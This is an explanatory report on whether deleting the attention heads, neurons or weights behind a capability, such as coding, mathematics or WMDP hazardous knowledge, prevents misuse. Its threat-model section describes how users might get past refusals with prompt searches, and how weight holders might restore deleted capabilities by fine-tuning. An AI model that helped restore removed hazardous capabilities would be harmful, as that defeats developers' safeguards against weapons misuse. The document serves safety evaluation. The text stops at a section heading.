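# Does Removing the Units Behind a Hazardous Capability Block Its Misuse?

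## What it means to locate a capability and remove it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Some of what it learns has both good and bad uses. For example, the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Researchers in interpretability, who study how these networks work internally, often find that a particular skill depends on a surprisingly small part of the network. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by about 41 percentage points, while its average on general benchmarks fell by one point.

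Suppose somebody found five heads that did the same for virology. A developer might delete them, confirm that the model fails a virology test, and release the rest to the public. The question here is whether finding the few units behind a hazardous capability predicts that deleting them will stop people from misusing the model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as separate models with different capabilities for different users, so that a vaccine laboratory gets the virology and an anonymous member of the public does not. A developer can achieve this by training each version from scratch on filtered text, but every version then needs a full training run. Deleting units from one finished model would take almost no compute. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets out four things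 a developer would want from such a deletion, the last of which causes most of the difficulty: the hazardous capability should go, general ability should stay, authorised researchers should still have access to a complete version, and the public version should remain safe after ordinary further training.

Loose terminology also causes some of the trouble. People use "localised" for at least five different findings, and "removed" for anything that lowers a test score.

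### The parts one can delete

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The intermediate values inside an MLP block are its neurons. Heads and MLP blocks all read from a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and add their outputs back into it. An early part's output can therefore affect every later part, and setting a part's output to zero is enough to silence it. All of these steps use weights, the individual numbers that training adjusts, and Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them.

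The choice of unit changes the problem a good deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined five models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A head is easy to find and delete, but it may do many jobs. Neurons are more likely to do only a few jobs each, but there are hundreds of thousands of them to search.

Some models come with larger detachable parts. A mixture-of-experts model has many separate blocks, called experts, where an ordinary model has one MLP block, and only a few of them work on any given token. For a token with vector x, a component called the router computes a score for every expert, r(x) = Wx, and keeps the K experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

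y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), over the K chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) its weight. Each expert has its own row in the router's matrix W. To delete an expert, a developer discards its weights and that row, and the router then chooses among the experts that remain. Roland and colleagues use something simpler. Their modules are small extra MLPs beside the main one, with no router at all, and whoever runs the model sets a switch for each module to 1 or 0.

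### Switching a unit off

Before permanently removing a unit, researchers test what it does by ablation. They overwrite the unit's output while the model runs and see what the model gets worse at. Ablation methods differ in what they replace the output with. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a set of texts, resample ablation uses its output on another text picked at random, and counterfactual ablation uses its output on a carefully matched text.

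*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of such matching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The two prompts share a language and sentence form and differ only in the landmark. If an experimenter runs the first prompt but overwrites a unit with its value from the second, the answer shifts only if the unit carries information about the landmark. Zeroing the same unit would also remove anything it contributes to grammar or to recognising that the sentence is in English.

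The choice of replacement value affects how much damage overwriting a unit does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of this damage. The first is deletion, in which later layers lose information they needed. The second, which they call "spoofing", occurs when the replacement value misleads later layers, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To see how much each matters, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage. Like zero, this constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from writing zeros must come from spoofing.

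On a task where the small model GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right person's name, replacing the median head or MLP block with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By that measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from disrupting later components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes the same point less formally, calling zero ablation the more "aggressive" option because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones after it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the objection that both zeros and means can be too far from any value the unit would really produce.

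Deleting a head is the same as zero ablation, because a missing head adds nothing to the residual stream, so a developer who deletes one will see a real fall in the score. But if much of that fall comes from spoofing, it overstates what the model has lost, and a little further training may be enough for the later layers to adjust. Li and Janson did not test whether further training has this effect, but the possibility follows fairly naturally from their distinction. It is a reason to distrust a large ablation effect as a measure of how much a unit held.

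Choosing which units to ablate is also difficult. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one takes too long, so researchers usually rank them by an attribution score. A common method takes two matched inputs, measures how much a unit's output changes between them, and multiplies that change by the gradient, meaning the sensitivity of the answer to the unit's output. This scores every unit at once, but different scoring methods can disagree badly. Li and Subramani ran two well-regarded methods on the same tasks and compared the heads and MLP blocks that each selected, measuring overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The two methods' sets for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the selection more than the choice of task did, which is a problem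 if the selected units are to be deleted.

### Five meanings of "localised"

Necessity is what ablation tests most directly: the skill suffers without these units. Since removing any large chunk of a network does some harm, the test needs a control. Li and Subramani ablate a random set of units of the same number and type, and define

necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the located set ablated) / accuracy of the intact model.

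Sufficiency means that the units can produce the skill by themselves. Bair and colleagues tested this by keeping the heads they had identified and knocking out most of the others, and the model performed quite poorly. The heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient.

A less demanding test is also called sufficiency, but it provides weaker evidence. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores one unit to the value it had on the clean prompt, and checks whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the limitation with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer fetches the word "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer because its clean value already includes the head's contribution, even though the neuron needed the head to reach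 that value.

Concentration is about how unevenly the skill's dependence falls across the network. Put the N units in order of the size of their attribution scores s, largest first. A simple measure for the top k is then

C(k) = (|s₁| + … + |sₖ|) / (|s₁| + … + |s_N|).

If ten heads out of a thousand account for 80% of the total score, C(10) is 0.8. C(10) is calculated from the scores, so it is only as reliable as they are.

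Specificity is how little everything else suffers. The simplest version subtracts one drop in accuracy from another:

S = drop on the target skill − average drop on other skills.

For example, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models and overwrote them with counterfactual values. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains, so S is 23.4.

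Li and Subramani reverse the comparison by keeping the task fixed and asking whether ablating its own units hurts performance more than ablating the units found for another task. The gap was 29.4 percentage points for neurons under one attribution method, but only 0.7 points for heads and MLP blocks. These coarser units passed the necessity test for most tasks but failed this test because every task relied on much the same components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks.

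Li and Subramani also checked how far the units for single examples of a task agree with each other. Units that recurred in at least half the examples made up 88.6% of a typical example's set at the coarse level, but only 3.9% at the neuron level. Deleting the neurons that mattered for one batch of questions may therefore miss many that matter for the next. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results describe only the prompts in the experiment.

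Deletion, however, requires that the units hold the only copy of the information and that the model cannot easily rebuild it from what is stored elsewhere. None of the tests above establishes this. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that tests of a model's output cannot distinguish erased knowledge from obscured knowledge. They also argue that an attribution method cannot serve as the ground truth, since a second method would then be graded only on its agreement with the first. They instead planted invented personal details in weights chosen beforehand. A later section discusses this and similar experiments.

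### Two invented examples

Two toy models show how these properties come apart. All the numbers are invented. In both cases the model takes a four-way multiple-choice test on some hazardous subject, where guessing scores 25%, and the intact model scores 85%. That leaves 60 points above chance to remove. Two ratios are useful:

share removed = (score before − score after ablation) / (score before − chance)

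share still removed = (score before − score after retraining) / (score before − chance)

In the first toy model, units U and V each hold a complete copy of the knowledge, and either one suffices. A third unit, W, helps a little with laying out the answer. An experimenter ablates them one at a time:

| Units ablated (invented model) | Score | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85% | 0% |
| U | 85% | 0% |
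| V | 85% | 0% |
| W | 79% | 10% |
| U and V | 25% | 100% |

When each unit is ablated alone, removing U or V has no measured effect, so W accounts for all of the measured dependence. Concentration is therefore perfect, C(1) = 1, but in the wrong unit. A developer who relied on this result would delete W, which would remove a tenth of the capability and leave two full copies behind.

This is an OR gate, and the restoring test described above handles it better. If the experimenter spoils the whole run and then restores U alone, the answer comes back, and the same happens with V. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends restoring units to find the members of an OR gate and breaking them to find the members of an AND gate, where every part is needed. But nobody knows in advance which gate they are dealing with. Real models do contain something like V, since they have backup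 heads that take over when a main head is missing, as a later section describes.

In the second toy model, the facts are spread across many units, and one further unit, G, retrieves them when the model is asked a question. Ablating G drops the score from 85% to 28%, so the share removed is 57/60, or 95%. Other subjects lose one point, so S is 56. If the ablated model is then trained briefly on a few hundred ordinary biology questions, another unit learns to retrieve the facts. The score returns to 82%, and the share still removed falls to 3/60, or 5%.

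Compare a model in which G really did hold the only copy of the facts:

| Invented model | Before | After ablating G | Share removed | After retraining | Share still removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G fetches facts that lie elsewhere | 85% | 28% | 95% | 82% | 5% |
| G holds the only copy | 85% | 28% | 95% | 31% | 90% |

The two models match on necessity, specificity, and the score that a developer would publish, so only retraining them reveals the difference.

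To interpret the 31%, we also need to know how a model that never learned the subject scores after the same training. If it also reaches 31%, the few points regained in the second row are what the training would give any model, and the knowledge was *removed*, meaning that regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. In the first row, the knowledge was only *suppressed*. A careful experimenter would also give the intact model the same training, in case it improves too and the 85% needs adjusting.

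### Who is trying to get it back

Whether a deletion "blocks misuse" depends on who is doing the misusing, and on what they can do to the model.

A user who can only type prompts has the least power over a model. They can rephrase a request, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or run software that searches for odd strings of text that get past the model's training to refuse. One of Boglioni and colleagues' criteria for successful unlearning is therefore that the effect carries over to new wordings of the forgotten questions. Deletion should work well against such a user because, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark*, even someone who gets past the refusals can't extract knowledge the model lacks. The risk, as in the first toy model, is that a different wording reaches a copy of the knowledge that nobody tested for.

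Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples without giving them the weights. Those customers can carry out the retraining in the second toy model. But Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that the company could remove hazardous knowledge after the customer's training and before deploying the customised model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone from removing the filters around the model and training it on whatever they like, for as long as they can afford. Li and colleagues say that their unlearning method does not hold up in this situation. To test whether a capability is gone, Roland and colleagues train the model on 512 sequences from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens, which they describe as modeling a limited adversary. They expect that an adversary with much more data or computing power would partly recover the capability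 even in a model that never saw the subject, so nobody can promise complete safety. It is fair to require that a deletion leave the holder of the weights no better off than someone who starts from such a model.

Finally, developers who mean no harm may restore a removed capability when they train their models further, for example to follow instructions better or to write better code. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Doshi and Stickland in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to the hazardous subject restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which concerns continually updated models, accordingly requires that removed capabilities stay removed through the updates. A developer who removes a capability, trains the model further, and releases it without testing again could release the capability by accident.

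Ranking these people from weak to strong and testing only against the strongest would be a mistake, because a deletion could survive a short, targeted attack and still be undone by long training on harmless data, or the reverse. The developer trains on harmless data, but on a lot of it. Jin and colleagues used 250 million tokens to imitate ordinary later training, about 500 times as many as Roland and colleagues used in their hostile test.

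### What a WMDP score measures

Several of the cases ahead measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version that appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024 as *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from scenarios of how a model might help an attacker. Publishing real weapons knowledge would defeat the purpose, so the questions cover research that comes before the dangerous step, closely related topics, or single components of the dangerous knowledge. To score a model, Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as its answer.

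Random guessing scores 25%, so raw drops in score can mislead. Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions. An 18-point drop would reduce its cybersecurity score to chance but remove less than half of its above-chance score in biology.

Li and colleagues state that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, whereas a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. This seems reasonable for a newly trained model, but much less convincing for one that has just been altered to lower its score. The fetching unit in the second toy model illustrates one way a score can collapse while the facts remain in the model, and Bair and colleagues found a cruder mechanism in real models. In the two smallest Llama models they studied, with one and three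 billion weights, switching off a single head reduced WMDP scores to roughly chance. It did the same to scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in the same four-option format, but did not harm performance on their other general benchmarks. Since one head could not plausibly hold all of virology, chemistry and law, the more likely explanation, which Bair and colleagues favour, is that the head helps these small models answer knowledge questions in that format. They found no such head in the eight-billion-weight model.

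A steady MMLU score alongside a fallen WMDP score is therefore useful, since it makes this explanation unlikely, but it does not make WMDP a measure of harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice can miss hazards that appear only when a model works through a whole task, and that picking the right answer does not show whether a model would give a user timely and useful help with an attack. A low score does not rule out harm either, because a model that can no longer pick the right answer may still be able to explain a laboratory procedure in prose.

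## Attention heads and neurons that mathematics and coding depend on

The straightforward way to find the five attention heads that matter most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B is to switch off each of its 1,024 heads in turn, select the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeat until five are selected. That takes 5,120 runs of the test. Bair and colleagues got most of the same damage with 100 runs by switching off about twenty heads at once and then working out which ones caused it. Their shortcut relies on two assumptions, one of which is important for anyone who wants to delete a capability.

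### Finding five heads in a hundred runs

In each run, the experimenters set the outputs of a random set of attention heads to zero while the model answers the same 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. They balance the sets so that every head is off about equally often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting switched off 2% of the heads per run, so each head was off in about two of every hundred runs.

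A regression then shares out the blame. Let M be the number of runs and y the list of accuracies, one per run. Φ is a grid with a row for each run and a column for each head, holding 1 where the head was off and 0 where it was on. The unknown x has one entry per head, the change in accuracy from switching that head off. The estimate is

x̂ = argmin over x of (1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where β₀ is the accuracy with every head on. The first term penalises values of x that predict the accuracies badly. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all the effects and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, here 0.01, which pushes most of the effects to exactly zero. Without it, 100 accuracies could never settle 1,024 unknowns. Statisticians call this method the Lasso. The experimenters take the five heads with the most negative effects, switch them all off, and run the full test.

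The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. It also assumes additivity, meaning that switching off several heads together should lower performance by about the sum of the drops from switching off each one alone. Bair and colleagues treat any departure from additivity as noise.

Additivity fails when two heads can each substitute for the other, as in the toy model where units U and V each hold a full copy of the knowledge. The search would almost certainly miss such a pair. With 2% of heads off per run, any given pair is off together about once in 2,500 runs, so a hundred runs will usually include no such case and provide no evidence in the regression that either head matters.

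Additivity also fails when heads form a chain, because losing any one does as much damage as losing them all. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of the heads behind sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user), contains a likely example. Switching off six heads together had only 17–24% of the summed effect of switching off each one separately. The paper attributes this to the heads compensating for each other, but a chain fits about as well, since removing all six links would have a sixth (17%) of the summed effect. For the top ten heads, though, the joint effect on two of the three kinds of sycophancy was 27–48% larger than the sum.

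Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimated the effects of individual heads and the interactions between them, and used both to choose which heads of Llama 3.1 8B to keep for a US history exam. The models they pruned this way scored higher than those pruned with the Lasso. Bair and colleagues reply that their method needs additivity to hold only roughly, and only for the few heads that matter. In their comparison on GSM8K, their method with 300 runs lowered the model's score by 41.1 points and *ProxySPEX* with 500 runs lowered it by 41.9, although they had the resources to search only three layers with *ProxySPEX*.

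That is a fair defence of using the Lasso to find heads whose removal hurts performance, but it doesn't show that the Lasso finds every head a skill could use. Results from the slow search suggest that it misses some. On a rhyming task, removing the five heads found by the slow search lowered the score by 59.3 points, compared with 34.5 for the five found by the fast search.

### What five heads cost

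The coding tests were MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of short Python exercises. Guessing scores almost nothing on GSM8K or MBPP, so the share of the skill lost is the drop in score divided by the starting score. The figures below are averages over three repetitions of the search, and the shares are calculated from those averages.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | Share lost | MBPP, before and after | Share lost |
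|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 69% | 32.2 → 25.3 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 62% | 46.2 → 35.8 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 52% | 58.4 → 46.7 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 50% | 53.6 → 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 73% | 37.6 → 2.7 | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 51% | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100% |

The largest drop in mathematics, 60 points, is in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by only about six points on GSM8K and one on MBPP, so the located heads matter more than random ones. Replacing the located heads' outputs with their averages (mean ablation) lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 when they were set to zero, so the drop is not mainly a side effect of using zeros. Averages can also mislead later layers, as Li and Janson found, which may account for some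 of the remaining drop. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, mean ablation lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50 whether it was applied to supposed reasoning heads or to a comparison set.

The Qwen coding results are the least trustworthy in the table, even though they look the strongest. Before any ablation, MBPP scores fall as the Qwen models get bigger, from 53.6 to 37.6 to 36.0, yet the 14B model is unlikely to be the worst of the three at programming. The test probably measures, in part, whether a model presents its program in the expected form. If so, a fall to zero after ablation could mean that the model no longer uses that form, rather than that it can't program.

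Averaged over four tests, general ability fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points across all the models and skills. Some individual scores fell further. Removing the coding heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, from 80.4 to 71.3. All four tests offer a fixed set of answers, so they would not reveal whether a model had become worse at writing at length.

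For misuse, it matters more whether removing the heads found with one test also lowers scores on another test of the same skill, because users will not phrase their requests like GSM8K questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing heads chosen on GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums, by 60.2 points, and removing heads chosen on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Removing the coding heads chosen on MBPP lowered the HumanEval score by 15.9 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score by more than two-thirds but barely lowered the Arithmetic score, from 51.7% to 49.7%, so a developer who checked only GSM8K would have wrongly concluded that most of the model's mathematical ability was gone.

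Bair and colleagues also located heads for swearing, the behaviour in their main experiments closest to one a developer might want to delete. In one search on Llama 3.1 8B, a single head accounted for an 82% drop in swear words. But they used only twelve prompts and counted words that matched a list of profanities, so the count would also have fallen if the model had refused or written asterisks.

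### Necessary but not sufficient

The mathematics heads perform poorly by themselves, so Bair and colleagues conclude that critical processing happens elsewhere in the network. Deleting five heads from Llama 3.1 8B therefore leaves that processing in place, along with 99.5% of the heads and every MLP block.

The heads' function makes this more worrying. Two of them, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, alone account for a 35-point drop on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Heads like these seem to move the numbers to where the model does the arithmetic. If so, they resemble unit G in the second toy model, which retrieved facts stored in other units, and further training would only need to teach some other head to attend to the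 right numbers. A later section discusses how readily networks compensate this way.

Even with no further training, the model without its five heads still solves 38% of the GSM8K problems. That is a large drop for an interpretability experiment, but a similar drop in a hazardous capability would not block misuse, because half the capability would remain.

### Heads that many skills need

The search sometimes returned heads that damage nearly every ability when zeroed. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the results above. All three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models had universal heads, always in the first two layers. Zeroing head 29 in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2% and its scores on both coding tests to zero. The model then often repeated one sentence of its working on mathematics problems, and it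 answered every MBPP exercise with the same function for checking whether a number is prime.

Removing the same head lowered the WMDP biology score from 72.5% to 25.1%, which is chance, but it also lowered MMLU to 23.2%, so nobody would release the model. The WMDP score alone would have made this look like a perfect deletion of hazardous biology. The filtering matters because the regression is run on one task at a time and can't distinguish a head that only mathematics depends on from one that every task depends on.

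Removing other heads can help a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves performance on a task, and found one for each of the twelve combinations of model and task that they report. Most gains were small, but SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, went from 70.4% to 83.5% on Arithmetic. They attribute the gains to competition between tasks. In a toy model with three heads, they proved that ordinary training puts a feature that one task needs and another doesn't into a single head. With probability 4/9, removing that head quadruples the first task's error and eliminates the second's.

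A developer who deletes heads should therefore check for skills that improved as well as skills that got worse. Someone who holds the weights could also search, without any training, for deletions that strengthen a capability. Nguyen and colleagues tried this only on harmless tasks. Their search first tests heads one at a time, so it can rule out heads that help only in combination.

### Neurons in larger models

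Heads are coarse units, and the arithmetic may happen in the MLP blocks. In August 2026, Han and colleagues examined these blocks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They grouped tasks by the network in the human brain that handles them, though this grouping is partly a hypothesis because neuroscientists have not tested many of the tasks on people. Mathematics and code both fall under formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks: nine in arithmetic, four in logic, and seven in code and simple algorithms. Most of the coding tasks require the model to predict what a short Python function will print, which is much easier than writing one.

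Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". These pairs are the matched inputs for the attribution scores, and the top-scoring 0.1% is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. The experimenters then overwrote the neurons found for one task with counterfactual values while the model worked on a different task.

In formal reasoning, deleting the neurons for one task lowered scores by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points elsewhere. Social reasoning was much less distinct, with drops of 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even within a domain, tasks relied on mostly different neurons. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains, so deleting one task's neurons would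 leave most of the neurons for another task in that domain intact. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, likewise found little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with three kinds of ablation. The pattern held under all three, but the size of the effect varied. The table shows the points lost on other tasks in the same domain, and the last column shows the points lost in the other domains after zeroing.

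| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero | Zero, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual values do the most damage because they push the model towards the wrong answer instead of just withholding information. They can show that a neuron takes part in a task, but a developer can't ship a model that receives misleading values tailored to each question. Deleting neurons means setting them to zero, which lowered the formal reasoning score by 6.2 points, about a fifth of the drop caused by counterfactual values.

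A developer could delete more neurons, but this would also do more damage to other domains. With counterfactual values in the same model, widening the set from the top 0.05% to the top 5% of neurons raised the average loss within a domain from 15.0 to 43.0 points and the loss in other domains from 1.2 to 16.6.

In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026, *Decodable But Not Detachable*) zeroed the 2% of neurons that were most selectively active on code. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 16 to 24 points more than when they zeroed random neurons. Removing a model's coding ability to prevent cyberattacks would therefore probably remove much of its mathematical ability too.

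### Does a bigger model keep its skills in fewer places?

Bair and colleagues say that larger models localise more strongly, but their table only partly supports this. Among the Llama models, the loss in mathematics rises with size from 22.8 to about 41 points, but the smaller models started with lower scores, and the share lost falls from 69% to 52%. The Qwen models show no steady trend in mathematics. The claim gets some support from the number of heads removed. Five heads are about 1% of the total in the smallest models and 0.26% in Qwen 2.5 14B, so removing a smaller part of the larger models causes a similar proportional loss. The transfer results also support the claim, since removing the GSM8K heads hardly affected Arithmetic in the 1B model but severely damaged it in the 3B and 8B models.

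The evidence on whether model size matters is also mixed for neurons. Han and colleagues found almost no separation between kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and can't do the reasoning tasks. But size made no visible difference among their six capable models, and a 70B model had the lowest loss within domains. Armstrong and colleagues found that removing language and code neurons did more damage in larger models, but each of their three sizes came from a different model family, so something other than size could be responsible.

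*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, from about 100 million to 30 billion weights. It examines neurons that respond alike in independently trained models. The number of these shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5–0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times the neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so they make up a smaller fraction. As models grow, the shared neurons also become more selective and shift towards specialities such as code and mathematics, while the rest stay less selective. Deleting the neurons behind a capability may therefore do less damage to other abilities in a larger model, but there are also more remaining neurons that could preserve part of that capability.

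### Hazardous knowledge, retraining and hostile prompts

Mathematics and coding are stand-ins here for hazardous capabilities, but Bair and colleagues also ran their search on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, in Llama 3.1 8B. The same procedure had halved the model's mathematics performance, but switching off the best five heads for WMDP lowered scores only from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry, and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. None of their search methods produced a large drop without switching off the universal heads.

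Armstrong and colleagues measured how each neuron's activity was divided among code and three human languages, and separately among four groups of academic subjects, one of them biomedical. A neuron with no preference would have 25% of its activity in each category. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on code or a single language. None of the 939,008 neurons reached that level for a subject group, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's internal activity more than 85% of the time. Their explanation is that biology and physics questions use much the same English, so training on them adjusts much the same weights.

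That explanation must be incomplete, because Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, which are also expressed in ordinary English. They used much larger models and chose neurons by their effect on the answer instead of by their activity, and either difference might matter. But they tested kinds of reasoning rather than bodies of knowledge, and none of their tasks was hazardous. The direct evidence on virology is the WMDP result, which is negative.

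Neither Bair and colleagues nor Han and colleagues retrained a model after ablating it or searched for prompts that might restore the skill. The closest they came was to change the test. One study moved from word problems to bare sums, and the other moved between sums in digits and sums in words. Bair and colleagues say they damage a model to locate a skill, whereas unlearning aims to remove knowledge reliably. Their ablation cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 78.5% to 37.8%, but they did not test whether a little fine-tuning on worked problems would raise it again.

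## A coding region in the weights, before and after compression

Switching off five attention heads cost Llama 3.1 8B only a fifth of its score on the MBPP coding exercises. Deleting smaller units can do far more damage to coding. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, chose coding as a low-risk stand-in for skills that a developer might want to delete, and removed it neuron by neuron. They scored each neuron n by

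score(n) = importance of n on code / (importance of n on general text + ε),

where importance is the neuron's average absolute output over a sample of text and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, scored the remaining neurons again, and repeated. The rescoring matters because other parts of a model can take over when one part goes.

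In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing accuracy at predicting the next token of code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. With the loss on general text limited to 5%, a developer could remove about 35% of the accuracy on code. Removing whole attention heads was much less selective than removing MLP neurons. In a smaller OPT model, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text was 65.6 points for neurons and 15.1 for heads.

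Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried the same method on four later models. They tested the models on whole mathematics problems and whole programs, which are harder to get right than the next token of a program. The method could remove mathematical skill while keeping coding skill. When they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of the neurons removed. They suggest that the two skills probably share neurons.

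### Choosing individual weights

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, look for coding in individual weights, which are smaller units still. They give each weight θⱼ an importance score on a collection of text:

I(θⱼ) = Σ over languages d of | θⱼ × Σ over texts x in d of ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ |.

L(x) is the model's error in predicting text x, and ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ, the gradient, is how fast that error changes with the weight θⱼ. Setting the weight to zero changes it by its full value, so the weight times the gradient estimates how much the error would change. The formula adds up these estimates within each language and then takes the absolute value, so a weight that helps with half of the Java programs and hurts the other half scores low.

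The estimate treats each weight separately and assumes that the error changes linearly with the weight. Neither assumption holds when an experimenter zeroes millions of weights together, so the scores are only useful for choosing which weights to remove. The evidence has to come from removing them and measuring the effect.

Kum and colleagues computed the scores twice, once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six human languages. They left Python out of the code because HumanEval, their coding test, uses it. The coding region is then

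R = (top k% of weights for code) − (top k% of weights for general text),

where the minus sign means leaving out every weight that appears in both lists. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 0.5% is about 35 million of the seven billion weights in the model's layers. The region contains about 24 million, so roughly a third of the most important weights for code were also among the most important for Wikipedia.

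An earlier experiment suggests how much depends on leaving out those shared weights. *Exploring Coding Spot* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same score but did not subtract the shared weights. Zeroing the top 0.25% in Llama 3.1 8B broke the whole model. HumanEval fell from 97.6 to 0, but the school mathematics test GSM8K also fell from 76.7 to 0.2, and the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 68.0 to 23.0, which is no better than guessing. The subtraction comes from *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which looked for mathematics weights. Deleting those weights without the subtraction also ruined reading comprehension and general knowledge, but the subtraction made the side effects in most cases about as small as those of deleting random weights.

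### A control of the same size

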